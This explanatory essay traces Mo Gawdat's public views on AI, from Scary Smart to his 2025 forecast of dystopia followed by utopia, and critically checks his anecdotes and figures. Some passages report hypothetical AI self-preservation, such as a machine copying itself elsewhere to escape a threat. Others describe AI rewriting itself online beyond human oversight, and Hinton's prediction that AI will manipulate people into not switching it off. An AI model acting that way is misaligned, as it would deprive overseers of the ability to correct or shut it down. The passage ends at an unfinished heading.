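# Mo Gawdat on AI: From Google X Executive to Forecaster of Dystopia and Abundance

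## From Google X to Scary Smart, 2007 to 2022

Mo Gawdat (born 1967) is an Egyptian author and former technology executive. He was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects such as self-driving cars and internet balloons, and left in 2018 to campaign for happiness. Since then he has become one of the most widely heard popular commentators on artificial intelligence, largely through podcasts. On his website, Gawdat says he has appeared six times on *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's interview show. He also quotes Bartlett telling Forbes that Apple had called the 2023 episode with Gawdat the year's most shared in its region. A documentary about him, *Chasing Utopia*, came out in 2026.

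The forecast Gawdat now repeats most often, of 12 to 15 years of dystopia followed by a utopia, dates from 2025, but most of its parts are older. By 2021 he had argued in print that nobody can stop AI, that people will misuse it, and that it may still be the best thing that ever happened to them.

### A commercial career

Gawdat studied civil engineering in Cairo and joined IBM Egypt as a systems engineer, then moved into government sales. His speakers' agency biography, Kruger Cowne's *Mo Gawdat*, next lists a post at the technology company NCR in Abu Dhabi, a regional manager's job at BAT, and seven and a half years at Microsoft, where he eventually ran the communications sector across emerging markets. Google hired him in 2007 to build its business in those markets, which he describes as taking Google to "the next 4 billion users". He led business strategy, planning, sales, business development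 and partnerships at Google X, according to Community of Writers' *Mo Gawdat*, which was written while he still worked there. He left in February 2018.

These are mainly commercial roles. Gawdat describes himself differently, as a geek from the age of seven and "a very, very serious computer programmer" who wrote code into his fifties. Both descriptions can be true, since an executive can also program, but his publicity tends to blur them. When the property finance company Walker & Dunlop had him on its webcast, it introduced him as having worked on Google Brain, Google's AI research team, and Waymo, its self-driving car project. He saw people building AI up close, but his job was to connect what they built to the market.

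### The robot arms and the yellow ball

Gawdat told Hugo Rifkind, who profiled him for *The Times* in September 2021, that AI was at first an afterthought to him. Then two systems delighted him. One, at Google, watched YouTube and began, without instruction, to look for cat videos. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, presented the other in a confidential briefing. It went from beginner to the best Atari player in the world in six hours.

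A room of robot arms at Google X frightened Gawdat. The arms were practising on baskets of children's toys. Each one reached down, failed to grip anything, and held its gripper up to a camera so the system could log the failure. Gawdat's office was one floor up, and he walked past for weeks expecting nothing to come of it. One Friday after lunch he saw an arm pick up a soft yellow ball. He said in Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, a June 2023 interview, that by Monday morning every arm was picking up every yellow ball. In the version he gave Rifkind two years earlier, the skill spread in one day, and two days later the arms could pick up anything.

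Google published work very like this in March 2016. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. The researchers used these attempts to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its own internal numbers to fit examples, to estimate from a camera image whether a proposed movement was likely to end in a successful grasp. The controller used the network to score 64 possible movements, kept the best six, sampled new ones around those, and after three rounds moved the arm in the most promising direction. It did this two to five times a second. The accompanying blog post, *Deep Learning for Robots* (Levine, 2016), gives the total practice as about 3,000 robot-hours, or some four months of round-the-clock work for a single arm. The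 link to the farm Gawdat walked past is an inference. The arms practised on household and office objects, and neither document mentions a yellow ball, but Levine thanks colleagues at X and the period fits.

If it is the same farm, part of the anecdote is accurate, because the arms did learn as a group. Levine describes how each day's attempts trained the network and the robots ran the new version the next day, so a skill could appear in every arm overnight, though the paper counts only four such updates in the two months. Levine also makes the comparison with children, noting that a child grasps objects reliably after one year and takes about four years to acquire more precise grasps.

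The robots improved steadily rather than in a sudden leap. Arms moving at random succeeded on 10 to 30 per cent of attempts, so there were no weeks of failure before one lucky catch, and success rose to around 70 per cent over the two months. The team also retrained the network on parts of the data and had it clear a bin of unfamiliar objects. It failed on 47.5 per cent of its first 30 tries when trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 25 per cent when trained on half of them, and 17.5 per cent when trained on all of them. That final result is well short of being able to pick up "anything at all". Gawdat said in 2023 that the system was better than humans at picking up the ball, but Levine's post opens by describing the gap between human and robot motor skills as "vast".

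The robot arms learned to grasp from their own attempts, not by observing people, and this is the detail that matters most for Gawdat's later thinking. Engineers counted a grasp as successful if the gripper had stopped more than a centimetre short of closing, or if the picture of the bin changed when the arm dropped what it held. But Gawdat told Rifkind that when he saw the arms, he realised that they were "very, very fast children" and that they were observing us.

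### Why he left

In 2023, Gawdat said of the yellow ball, "This is when I decided to leave." If the dates above are right, he then stayed for nearly two years. He also had another reason to go. His son Ali died in 2014, aged 21, after a medical error during a routine appendectomy, and Gawdat began writing about happiness seventeen days later. In April 2016, a month after the grasping paper, he was already giving a talk under the title of his first book (HKUST, *Solve for Happy*, 2016). Some accounts attribute his departure entirely to his work on happiness. Mr Feelgood's *How to Engineer Happiness*, for instance, describes him leaving Google X to work on One Billion Happy, his campaign to make a billion people happier, and does not give AI as a reason.

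Worry about AI was already among Gawdat's stated reasons when he left Google. The campaign's announcement, PRWeb's *#onebillionhappy* (2018), was issued a month later. Its headline says that he left to guide the impact of AI, and its text presents happiness as a way of shaping what machines learn. In it, Gawdat compares AI to an 18-month-old infant. He answers the question of how to contain it with "You don't," and adds that the best way to raise wonderful children is to be a wonderful parent. Neither the announcement nor Davies (2018), *Google exec ditches Moonshot labs for hippy life*, which is based on Gawdat's LinkedIn video of the same month, mentions the robot arms, and the single moment of decision appears only in later tellings.

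*Solve for Happy* (2017) also informs his view of AI, though less obviously. In its central equation, people are happy when the events of their lives, as they see them, match or beat their expectations. Because he treats emotions as calculations, he readily attributes them to computers. In 2023 he defined fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than this one, and said that a machine that foresaw a tidal wave heading for its data centre could make that judgement and copy itself elsewhere. He concludes that AI will feel, perhaps more than people do. His definition covers what fear is about and what it makes a creature do, but not whether anything feels afraid, a question he passes over quickly.

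### The argument of Scary Smart

In the autumn of 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Gawdat published *Scary Smart*, promising in the subtitle to tell readers how they can save the world. He bases the book on what he calls the three inevitables: AI will not be stopped, it will become far smarter than humans, and bad things will happen.

He bases the first on competition. His example in the book is a woman who designs an Audi on the company's website and decides to think about it for a day or two. Within moments, BMW shows her an advert for a nearly identical car. AI has worked out what she wants, how likely she is to buy and where to place the advert, which no human could do fast enough. A carmaker that gave up this tool would lose to one that kept it, and the same goes for armies and stock traders. In a May 2023 speech, *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*, Gawdat (2023) called this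 a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party would be better off if all held back, yet each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. He cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had responded to a call for a six-month halt by saying that stopping alone, without government coordination, would endanger the company.

That shows why no company stops by itself, but Pichai's answer, as Gawdat reports it, leaves open a way to stop them all. Gawdat distrusts it because a rival might carry on in secret, and so might a 14-year-old writing code in a garage. The secret rival is a serious problem for any agreement, but the teenager is a smaller one because the most capable models need data centres that cost billions and are hard to hide.

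Three terms help explain the second inevitable. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats humans at any human task, and *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Gawdat conflates the two. In 2023 he defined AGI as the moment when today's specialised networks join into one or several brains, each "massively more intelligent than humans", which is superintelligence by the ordinary definition. His *singularity* is the point at which machines far surpass humans and nobody can predict what follows. He takes the image from physics, where the known laws hold up to the edge of a black hole but may not hold beyond it.

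Gawdat bases these expectations on the limits of the human brain. People forget, do one thing at a time and pass on knowledge slowly, whereas a self-driving car can instantly share what it learns at a corner with every other car. According to Shortform, which publishes detailed book summaries, he also expected quantum computers, which exploit the physics of very small particles, to speed up the approach to AGI. They have played no real part so far, and the progress since 2021 has come on conventional chips.

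His third inevitable covers three kinds of harm, none of which requires a killer robot. People will use AI to gain wealth and power through manipulation, surveillance, cybercrime and weapons, and their systems will compete on their behalf. Mistakes will spread, because a machine running the food supply or a hospital may follow a badly worded instruction to the letter. Human work will also lose value, though in 2021 Gawdat was fairly mild on this point and thought that people who became good at working with AI would not necessarily lose their jobs.

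The book is gloomy until Gawdat explains why control will fail. In older software, a programmer worked out the solution and wrote it as instructions. In deep learning, the programmer sets up a process, feeds it examples and keeps the versions that do well, and the finished system follows rules that nobody wrote or can easily read. Gawdat infers that engineers do not decide what such a system values either. He thinks it picks up its values as a child does, by watching people, and at present it sees them setting AI to "selling, gambling, spying and killing", which he calls its four top uses. He likes to illustrate this with Superman, an infant with enormous powers who becomes a hero because his adoptive parents teach him to protect others, but who would have become a supervillain if they had been greedy.

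Gawdat therefore believes that everyone's behaviour matters. In the description of the book published by Pan Macmillan, his publisher, he says he wrote it for the reader, "the only one that can fix it", rather than for engineers or for officials who say they can regulate AI. His practical advice is modest compared with that claim. He advises people to spend less time on social media, ignore adverts and suggested content, avoid sharing fakes, and speak up against AI that spies or discriminates. He also wants people to treat one another better online, where machines read what they write, and to treat the machines with love.

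By the end of the book, he said in 2023, the three inevitables have become four, and the fourth is the hopeful one. He explained this hope in his May 2023 speech. Most people disapprove of hurting others, he argued, and the more intelligent people become, the better they see that wrecking the environment or killing off a species is a bad idea. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent machine should reach that conclusion too, and it would also notice that there are far more good people than the news suggests.

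This is hard to reconcile with the chapters on parenting. If great intelligence leads to kindness by itself, upbringing can affect only the years before the machines grow wise, and the reader is not really saving the world. But if upbringing decides the outcome, a good ending is not inevitable. In the same speech, Gawdat says he is convinced that AI will eventually lead to utopia, then says a few paragraphs later that the difference between utopia and dystopia is how humanity uses the superpower. The step from intelligence to kindness is also the weakest in the argument, because it extrapolates from human beings, who evolved to live in groups and depend on each other, to something with no such history. Gawdat himself likes to quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's warning that we have no way of making sure a machine will have our best interests in mind.

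### A billion times smarter

The publisher's description of *Scary Smart* on Goodreads includes the book's best-known number, predicting that AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049. Gawdat says machines will overtake people in perhaps 2029, a date he was already using in 2018 with the words "it is predicted".

Gawdat's dates draw on the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) sets out Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. Gawdat has also used 2045, which he gave in 2023 as the prediction in his book. But Kurzweil promises the billionfold gain to humans who have merged with their machines, while Gawdat uses the same figure to warn how far machines will surpass humans.

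Doubling something 30 times multiplies it by about 1.07 billion. If machines match human intelligence in 2029 and are a billion times smarter than humans in 2049, their intelligence must double 30 times in twenty years, or once every eight months. If they reach that level in 2045 instead, it must double about every six and a half months.

A claim of doubling needs a quantity that can be doubled. IQ is unsuitable because it ranks people against each other, and someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as clever as someone who scores 100. Computing power can be counted, and it can grow a billionfold given time, but ability does not grow in step with it. The grasping robots are a small example. Levine and colleagues trained their network on eight times as many attempts, containing sixteen times as many images, and its failure rate fell by a factor of less than three. That was a valuable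 improvement, but it did not make the robot sixteen times as good at grasping.

Gawdat's argument would be almost as strong without the billion figure. It requires machines to be far enough ahead for people to lose control of them, and a much smaller lead might be enough. The figure does give him a vivid comparison, which the reviewer for the IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, repeated in 2021. If AI is Einstein, humans are the flies, and the question is what would stop Einstein from swatting them.

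### Who teaches the machines

The IET's reviewer thought this a good question and Gawdat well placed to address it. Rifkind came away believing in the threat but only "half-convinced" overall, because he could not see how the remedy fitted the diagnosis. Gawdat had given up on the few thousand people who direct AI (the advertisers, warmongers and social media companies) because he thought competition bound them too tightly for them to change. Asked why it should be easier to change everybody else, Gawdat answered that it was not, "but it is the only way."

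It is the only way if machines really do take their values from how people in general behave. One technical objection is that models learn from data that somebody selects, and then from training that somebody designs. Davies raised an early form of this objection in 2018, noting that developers still controlled the flow of information into their systems, though he doubted that this would last. He also recalled the best evidence for Gawdat's view, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was praising Hitler within 24 hours. Tay shows how quickly a system can pick up the worst behavior of the people it learns from, but Microsoft chose to let strangers teach it.

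Since then, AI training has moved further from the picture of a child who watches the world. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on an enormous body of human writing, so Gawdat is right that human greed and cruelty go in, along with much else. But developers filter that writing, then train the model again on examples, ratings and written principles they choose, to change how it behaves. What the model learns in this second stage does not always carry over to new situations. Gawdat said he did not write the book for engineers, but even this imperfect training gives a few hundred of them, at a handful of companies, more say over a model's behavior than millions of polite social media users have.

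His advice makes more sense for the AI that most people were using in 2021. The systems that choose adverts and videos learn directly from what users click, so a person who stops clicking on enraging posts very slightly changes what such a system offers next. Language models, which became what most people meant by AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, get no such signal when somebody scrolls past a post.

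## The 2023 warnings

ChatGPT brought Gawdat the audience that *Scary Smart* had mostly missed. In an August 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he recalled that in 2021 he knew everybody in the media, but hardly anyone wanted to talk about AI. Then ChatGPT came out and "everything flips". He calls this AI's Netscape moment, after the 1990s web browser that introduced the public to the internet years after it began running.

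Steven Bartlett remembers it the same way. When Gawdat came on his show to promote the book, Bartlett asked his researchers to prepare for a conversation about happiness instead, because he thought nobody cared about AI. But Gawdat had some audience for the subject before ChatGPT's release. Rifkind had profiled him in *The Times*, and in October 2022, seven weeks before the release, Gawdat gave a keynote on AI at a conference of privacy professionals in Texas. The talk is available as IAPP's *Former Google chief business officer Mo Gawdat explores humanity's relationship with technology* (2022).

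### Emergency or urgency

*The Diary of a CEO* released the interview that made Gawdat widely known as a voice on AI on 1 June 2023. It lasted just under two hours and was labelled an "EMERGENCY EPISODE". Bartlett asked almost at once whether AI was an emergency. "I don't like the word," Gawdat replied. "It is an urgency." He feared that people would panic, as he thought they had over COVID.

Bartlett kept returning to the word "emergency". When he said that Gawdat's proposals sounded like one, Gawdat compared the situation to Tetris, where a player who has misplaced one block can carry on for a few minutes but knows how the game will end. Bartlett explained that he wanted to use the word because business writers advise companies facing disruption to stage a crisis, since people don't act otherwise. In the second half of the conversation, Gawdat remarked that people would change only if they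 were certain that "we're all screwed". Bartlett said again that this sounded like an emergency, and this time Gawdat agreed, calling it "beyond an emergency", though he still did not want to call it a panic.

Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google's moonshot division* (2023) and Business Insider's *A former Google exec warned about the dangers of AI* both used that phrase in their headlines. The journalists did not invent Gawdat's alarm, since the quotation was accurate and he also told Bartlett that people should protest in the streets. But neither article mentioned that he had objected to the word, or how hard his host had worked to overcome his reluctance.

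Business Insider's headline also quoted Gawdat calling AI "bigger than climate change". He said this twice, and the second time he argued that AI was more likely than the climate to cause something that disrupts the whole planet within the next two years. This doesn't show that AI is the bigger problem overall, because most of the damage from climate change builds up over decades, and almost any fast-moving risk would seem greater over two years.

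Coverage of his remarks on having children strayed further from what he said. Palmer (2023) quoted him in the Euronews article *Hold off from having kids* as saying that the risks were "so bad" that people who were not yet parents should hold off. That sentence is not in the published transcript. In the transcript, he suggests that people without children "maybe wait a couple of years", tells parents to go and kiss theirs, and says his reasons include the economy, geopolitics and the climate as well as AI. Palmer also reported that Bartlett, the host who had pressed for the word "emergency", had recently made Gawdat chief AI officer of his marketing agency, Flight Story.

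### Humans first, machines later

"I'm not afraid of the machines," Gawdat told Bartlett. He was afraid of what people would do with them, and gave the example of a Snapchat influencer who had made an AI copy of herself that her followers could pay to talk to. According to Fortune, it earned her $71,610 in a week.

He gave a fuller list that year on Hala Taha's podcast *Young and Profiting*: job losses, which would also take away people's sense of purpose; AI in the wrong hands; the concentration of power; and the end of truth. On power, he argued that profit goes to whoever owns the means of automation, which was once the landlord, then the factory owner, and will now be the few companies whose models everyone else prompts. On truth, he told Taha that a Stanford study had found brunettes to be taller than blondes, then admitted that he had made it up and said she would remember it anyway.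 He wanted governments to criminalize publishing AI-generated material without labelling it.

He worried more about all of this than about machines turning on people. He could imagine two ways an AI might wipe out humanity of its own accord. It might remove oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts its circuits, or clear people out of New York to make room for data centres, which he called pest control. He put the chance of either at zero for at least the next 50 to 100 years, because he thought people using AI would do terrible damage long before machines got that far.

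That argument does not justify an estimate of zero. It would do so only if the human catastrophe were certain and bad enough to stop AI for good, and Gawdat believes neither. In the same interview, he said he expected the machines to make things better in the 2040s and everyone to be fine once they were in charge. If machines will be in charge, it matters a great deal whether they might want the oxygen gone. The real reason he is confident is that he believes intelligence leads to kindness. He says a person would protect a village from a tiger by killing the tiger, whereas life itself, which he considers more intelligent, would create more gazelles on the other side of the village.

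Gawdat was hopeful as well as fearful in 2023. He told Bartlett that utopia was possible, "possibly a likely scenario". He told Taha that AI was still an infant, would be an "angry teenager" until about 2037, and would then become a superintelligence that is good for everyone. He called the middle stage the "midterm dystopia" and said it was the only dystopia ahead. His forecast that made news two years later was similar, but in 2023 he still thought people could avoid the worst of the dystopia by acting at once. He also told Taha that he had left the hopeful fourth inevitable out of *Scary Smart* because the world wasn't ready for it, though he had told Bartlett that the book ends with it.

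He was calmer still in front of a business audience. In his 2023 talk at the Nordic Business Forum, he listed much the same dangers, then closed by saying that he didn't want to scare everyone too much and that "we'll most likely be fine anyway".

### Three mistakes and a failed pause

The June interview was most emotional when Gawdat described three things he said AI developers had always agreed not to do until they knew their systems were safe: putting AI on the open internet, teaching it to write code, and letting *agents*, programs that act on their own, work with it. Developers had done all three by 2023.

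He described the danger to Taha as a loop. An AI that can write code can write new versions of itself, and if it is online, it can put them anywhere. If other programs give it instructions, no person is left in the loop. He told Bartlett that a human might prompt ChatGPT 200 times a day, but an agent could do it two million times an hour.

The reasoning is sound as a description of how people could lose oversight, and Gawdat was careful to add that this had not happened yet. His claim that developers had agreed to these limits is less well supported, since he names no document or meeting and cites only "everyone I know". He also grants that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released ChatGPT so that the public could find problems early. His figures are inconsistent too. He told Bartlett that ChatGPT makes human code two and a half times better 25 per cent of the time, but told Taha that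 it makes 75 per cent of the code it reviews two and a half times faster.

Gawdat thought developers would not turn back because each had too much to lose, and he cited the open letter of March 2023 as proof. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked AI companies to stop work for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but no major company paused. Gawdat supported the letter's aim, which he described as giving safety work time to catch up. He estimated that 98 per cent of the money over the previous decade had gone into making AI more capable.

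The letter's failure is good evidence that companies will not stop voluntarily, but weaker evidence that an agreement backed by inspectors would fail. Gawdat calls nuclear arms control humanity's biggest success with this kind of dilemma, and attributes it partly to countries' ability to detect one another's tests. He says nobody can do the same for AI, though the data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide.

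### The 98 per cent tax

Since he thought a pause would fail, Gawdat proposed that governments tax AI-powered businesses at 98 per cent. The tax would slow the companies down and raise money for people who lost their jobs or for AI safety research. He told Fortune that governments could write proper rules while companies looked for ways around the tax.

Bartlett objected that a country acting alone would lose the business to Silicon Valley. Gawdat asked what the alternative was, since governments would need the money once people lost their jobs. Bartlett said he would move to Dubai and build his AI there. Gawdat replied, "Yeah, you're right," and asked whether he had ever claimed to have an answer. He then pointed out a problem with defining an AI business, which is that a company could call its product "advanced technological progress" and pay no tax. Too broad a definition is as much of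 a problem, because it would also cover BMW, whose well-timed advert is Gawdat's own example of why nobody can give up AI.

Few investors would pay for data centres under a 98 per cent tax, which leaves a company $2 of every $100 it makes. Gawdat later spoke of 70 or 80 per cent, which would leave $30 or $20. He never said whether he meant profit or revenue. OpenAI was losing money in 2023, so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing, while a 98 per cent tax on its revenue would have put it out of business. The tax was also meant both to slow the industry and to raise money for the unemployed, but the more it slowed the industry, the less it would raise.

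The tax fails for the same reason as the pause, and Gawdat conceded this when he called it "the same prisoner's dilemma". He added that countries without the tax would eventually run short of money because the gains would go to businesses rather than the public. That is an argument for taxing AI in some form, and at the Nordic Business Forum he asked only for a conversation about taxation and a *universal basic income*, a regular state payment to everyone.

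### Machines that feel

Gawdat also told Bartlett that AI is alive, has free will and feels emotions. A year earlier, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and Google fired him soon afterwards (Fortune, 2023). Gawdat's claim is broader than Lemoine's, which was about a particular system he had tested, and it depends on how "alive", "free will" and "emotions" are defined.

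Gawdat defines sentience, consciousness and fear by what a thing does. In his account, a sentient being begins, can end, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Consciousness is awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, and fear is a forecast of danger. He says people have more emotions than pufferfish because they can think further ahead, so a machine more intelligent than people should have more emotions than they do.

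These definitions are too broad. A chess program that detects it is about to lose its queen has forecast danger, but hardly anyone thinks it is frightened. Gawdat's example of a sentient thing is a tree, which sheds its leaves when the weather changes. Most people who ask whether a machine is conscious want to know whether being that machine feels like anything, and a list of its abilities does not settle that.

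Gawdat could answer that feeling is just the right kind of processing. Many philosophers believe something like this, though they usually require far more than one comparison between the present and the future. Others think consciousness depends on a living body. Nobody has a test that both sides accept, and a chatbot's claim to have feelings is weak evidence because it has learned from people's descriptions of theirs. Gawdat hedges more than the headlines suggest. He said that machines could not yet foresee a threat to their own code, and he told Taha that they "simulate being sentient very well", which a sceptic could also accept.

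### An IQ of 1600

To show how quickly AI was improving, Gawdat told Bartlett that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, compared with Einstein's 160. He said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, and that another leap of that size would mean an IQ of 1600.

Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 155 is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, which roughly one person in 8,000 reaches. The highest scorer among the world's eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. IQ measures where someone stands among other people, so a score of 1600, which is 100 standard deviations above average, has no meaning.

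Multiplying an IQ by ten makes no sense, because the result depends on the average of 100, which is only a convention. On the usual scale, ten times ChatGPT's 155 is 1550, or about 97 standard deviations above average. If psychologists had set the average at 0, ChatGPT's score would be 55, and ten times that would be 550, or about 37 standard deviations above average.

Gawdat was also inconsistent about the starting point. At the Nordic Business Forum he gave the score of 155 to GPT-3.5, the older model, which by his arithmetic would put GPT-4 at 1,550. People who used GPT-4 in 2023 found it impressive, but it also made mistakes that a careful child would not. He was right to expect much more capable models, and he could have supported that prediction by pointing to tasks that each new model could do for the first time.

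### Gawdat and Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton had made a similar comparison with climate change a month earlier. Hinton shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his decades of work on neural networks. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports him saying that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. Hinton was careful not to play down climate change, and his reason was different from Gawdat's. He said that people know how to deal with climate change, because they can stop burning carbon, but that it isn't clear what they should do about AI.

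Gawdat mentioned Hinton several times in the June interview, once in the phrase "whether it's Geoffrey or myself". Both had worked for Google, but Hinton helped invent the AI methods, while Gawdat worked on the business side. This difference matters most on the question of what the machines themselves might do, on which they disagreed. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought AI would soon be much more intelligent than people. He worried that it might take over, and about what bad actors would do with it. In October, he predicted that AI would learn to talk people out of switching it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*).

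Gawdat and Hinton both start from the fact that AI learns from human writing. Gawdat finds this hopeful because people can set a better example. Hinton warned that AI will have learned from everything Machiavelli wrote and will be able to manipulate people into acting for it.

Not all experts agreed with Hinton. Two weeks after Gawdat's interview, Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT and now runs the AI company Cohere, said fears of extinction distracted people from AI's real risks. Gawdat's order of priorities was closer to Gomez's than to Hinton's, though his tone was not.

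Hinton proposed more modest remedies. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic", partly because China would carry on. He wanted companies to keep developing AI while spending comparable resources on making it safe, though he said he wasn't sure there was a solution. Gawdat had also complained about the imbalance in spending between development and safety, but he thought it arrogant to imagine that people could control something a billion times smarter than themselves. He asked developers to leave any project they thought unethical, and everyone else to be a good parent to the machines.

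## The forecast of dystopia and then utopia, 2025 to 2026

Gawdat returned to *The Diary of a CEO* on 4 August 2025. He told Steven Bartlett that at the time of *Scary Smart* he had thought people could still change the course of AI, but he now believed they were heading for a short-term dystopia of 12 to 15 years. "There's no escaping that," he said. He said he had also begun building AI himself, so that at least some machines would come to understand people.

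He had forecast a bad stretch before, but in 2023 he thought quick action could spare people the worst of it. In his 2025 interview with Bartlett he gave up that hope, though not completely. Minutes later, in The Singju Post's transcript, he says that changing what AI magnifies is "completely within our hands", but he doubts that humanity has the awareness to do it.

The two statements are consistent if one is a forecast and the other is about what is possible. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, Gawdat likens himself to a physician giving a late-stage diagnosis, which is "not a death sentence". He says that the dystopia is inevitable because it has already started, but that people can affect how long it lasts and how bad it gets, and that it might even be a "blip". In June 2026 he again rejected the idea that the outcome is fixed,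 and the blurb for his next book, *Alive* (2027), reads: "The rise of superintelligence is inevitable. A dystopian future is not."

So Gawdat's forecast is milder than the phrase that made it famous. It is also harder to test, because a brief disruption and fifteen years of misery would both count as the dystopia he predicted.

In 2025 he advised governments to regulate how people use AI, not how it is designed. He argued that nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but cannot kill, but the law can punish someone who kills with one. The comparison is much weaker for autonomous weapons, which are among his greatest fears, because they choose their own targets, while a hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up.

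### FACE RIPS

Gawdat's account of the dystopia starts from the idea that tools magnify abilities people already have. A person walks at 5 kilometres an hour, and a car lets the same person travel many times faster. He says AI will magnify what people choose to do with it, and he thinks that at present this means "the evil that men can do". When Bartlett called the coming years an AI dystopia, Gawdat corrected him, saying it would be a "human-induced dystopia using AI".

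This explains surveillance and weapons better than it explains unintended harm. Gawdat mentions that early Nokia adverts showed people at parties. Mobile phones turned out differently, and that did not require an evil motive from anyone at Nokia.

FACE RIPS is his acronym for the parts of life that the dystopia will change: freedom, accountability, human connection, economics, reality, innovation and power. The final S only completes the word. His fullest explanation is in Sozai's *Ex-Google Exec*, a transcript of his interview with the YouTube channel Silicon Valley Girl, where he discusses most of them in pairs.

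He expects *power* to concentrate and spread at the same time. It will concentrate because, as he told Hala Taha in 2023, the profits go to whoever owns the means of automation. But cheap technology also lets weaker groups threaten stronger ones, as when the Houthis in Yemen attack warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drones that cost about $3,000. Gawdat thinks the powerful will respond to such threats with surveillance and forced compliance, and everyone will lose *freedom*. People may also lose freedom without noticing, for example if an AI agent books them on British Airways instead of Emirates because somebody else earns more from the sale.

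On *reality* and *connection*, he recalls exchanging texts, photos, voice messages and videos with a woman from a dating app for six weeks before they met. He came to feel close to her through messages that AI could now generate. He adds that it may suit those in power if citizens spend their time with machines, because people don't team up with AIs to start an uprising. He gives no evidence that anyone is planning this. On *innovation*, he calls AI our last, because he expects machines to do the inventing from then on. He also expects them to take the jobs, which would change *economics*.

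He believes *accountability* causes all the others. An influencer can give ruinous advice, a president can ignore the constitution and a developer can release a system that upends everyone's life, and nobody can make them answer for it. Gawdat uses Sam Altman's name for a type of person, the Californian disruptor who builds a future that no one else asked for. He exaggerates when he says that nobody in the world is accountable today, since companies pay damages and politicians lose elections. But accountability is also the most useful letter in the acronym, because legislators can write liability laws more easily than they can legislate against greed.

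War comes up in several of the letters. Gawdat puts world military spending in 2024 at $2.71 trillion and argues that armies fight partly to use up old weapons, so that lenders and manufacturers can profit from replacing them. Bartlett objected that arms makers cannot declare war themselves, and suggested that leaders want status more than money. That arms makers profit from wars doesn't show that they cause them. Some of Gawdat's sums are also doubtful. He says that 10 to 12 per cent of military spending would buy free health care for everyone on Earth, but that is $33 to $40 per person a year, which would not pay for a health service anywhere.

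### When nobody needs to hire

Gawdat defines capitalism as *labour arbitrage*, in which an employer pays a worker a dollar and sells the result for two. He says the definition still holds when production needs materials and machines, because other workers dug them up or built them and other employers took a margin on that labour too.

In Gawdat's forecast, employers stop buying labour because AI and robots do the work for less, and people without wages stop buying goods. He told Bartlett that consumer spending makes up 62 per cent of the American economy, and gave Silicon Valley Girl a range of 64 to 70 per cent. Businesses that cut staff to save money then find that nobody can afford what they make. Governments introduce a universal basic income and tax the owners of the AI platforms to pay for it. The owners see millions of people who cost them money and produce nothing, and they are powerful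 enough to insist on paying less. Gawdat compares the outcome to the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live above a ruined Earth and everyone else remains on it.

Gawdat conflates two endings here. In one, the economy collapses because customers have no money. In the other, the owners have machines that make whatever they want and don't need customers. But the money a company saves on wages goes to its owners, or to its remaining customers through lower prices, and an economy can keep going for a long time by building yachts, data centres and weapons for a few people. It slumps if the owners neither spend nor invest what they gain. The second ending, Elysium, is therefore the more coherent of his two fears. It also shows that profit can continue after labour arbitrage ends, although Gawdat says capitalism will end when labour arbitrage does.

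Whether owners could cut off everyone else is a political question. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Gawdat could reply that votes will count for less once a few companies control information and the state has autonomous weapons. His economic argument therefore holds only if his predictions about power, freedom and accountability also come true.

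Bartlett's main objection was that new technology creates new jobs. He half-remembered the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Bartlett said cheap programming could likewise mean everything becomes software. Gawdat called the idea of replacement jobs "Absolute crap", then said he was not sure about anything, and challenged Bartlett to name one job an AI or a robot could not do.

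Bartlett predicted a surge in festivals, community events and other work that depends on human contact, and gave his girlfriend's breathwork retreats as an example. Gawdat agreed that people would want these things, but asked how many such jobs there would be compared with accounting jobs, and who paid for the retreats. He said her customers were probably accountants, and that someone living on a basic income could not ask the government for extra money for a class. When Bartlett said his three assistants could do different work, such as looking after his sick dog, Gawdat wondered whether he would still need all three.

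His point about customers is good, because work based on human contact cannot absorb everyone else if everyone else has lost their income. The challenge to name a future job proves much less, since few people in 1990 could have named a social media manager. It matters more whether AI will do the new work too. Gawdat says earlier machines replaced physical labor and left people mental work, which AI now replaces. If he is right, the coal example is no reassurance about jobs. Jevons was writing about how much coal Britain burned, and an industry can sell far more while employing fewer people.

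### Three people in place of 350

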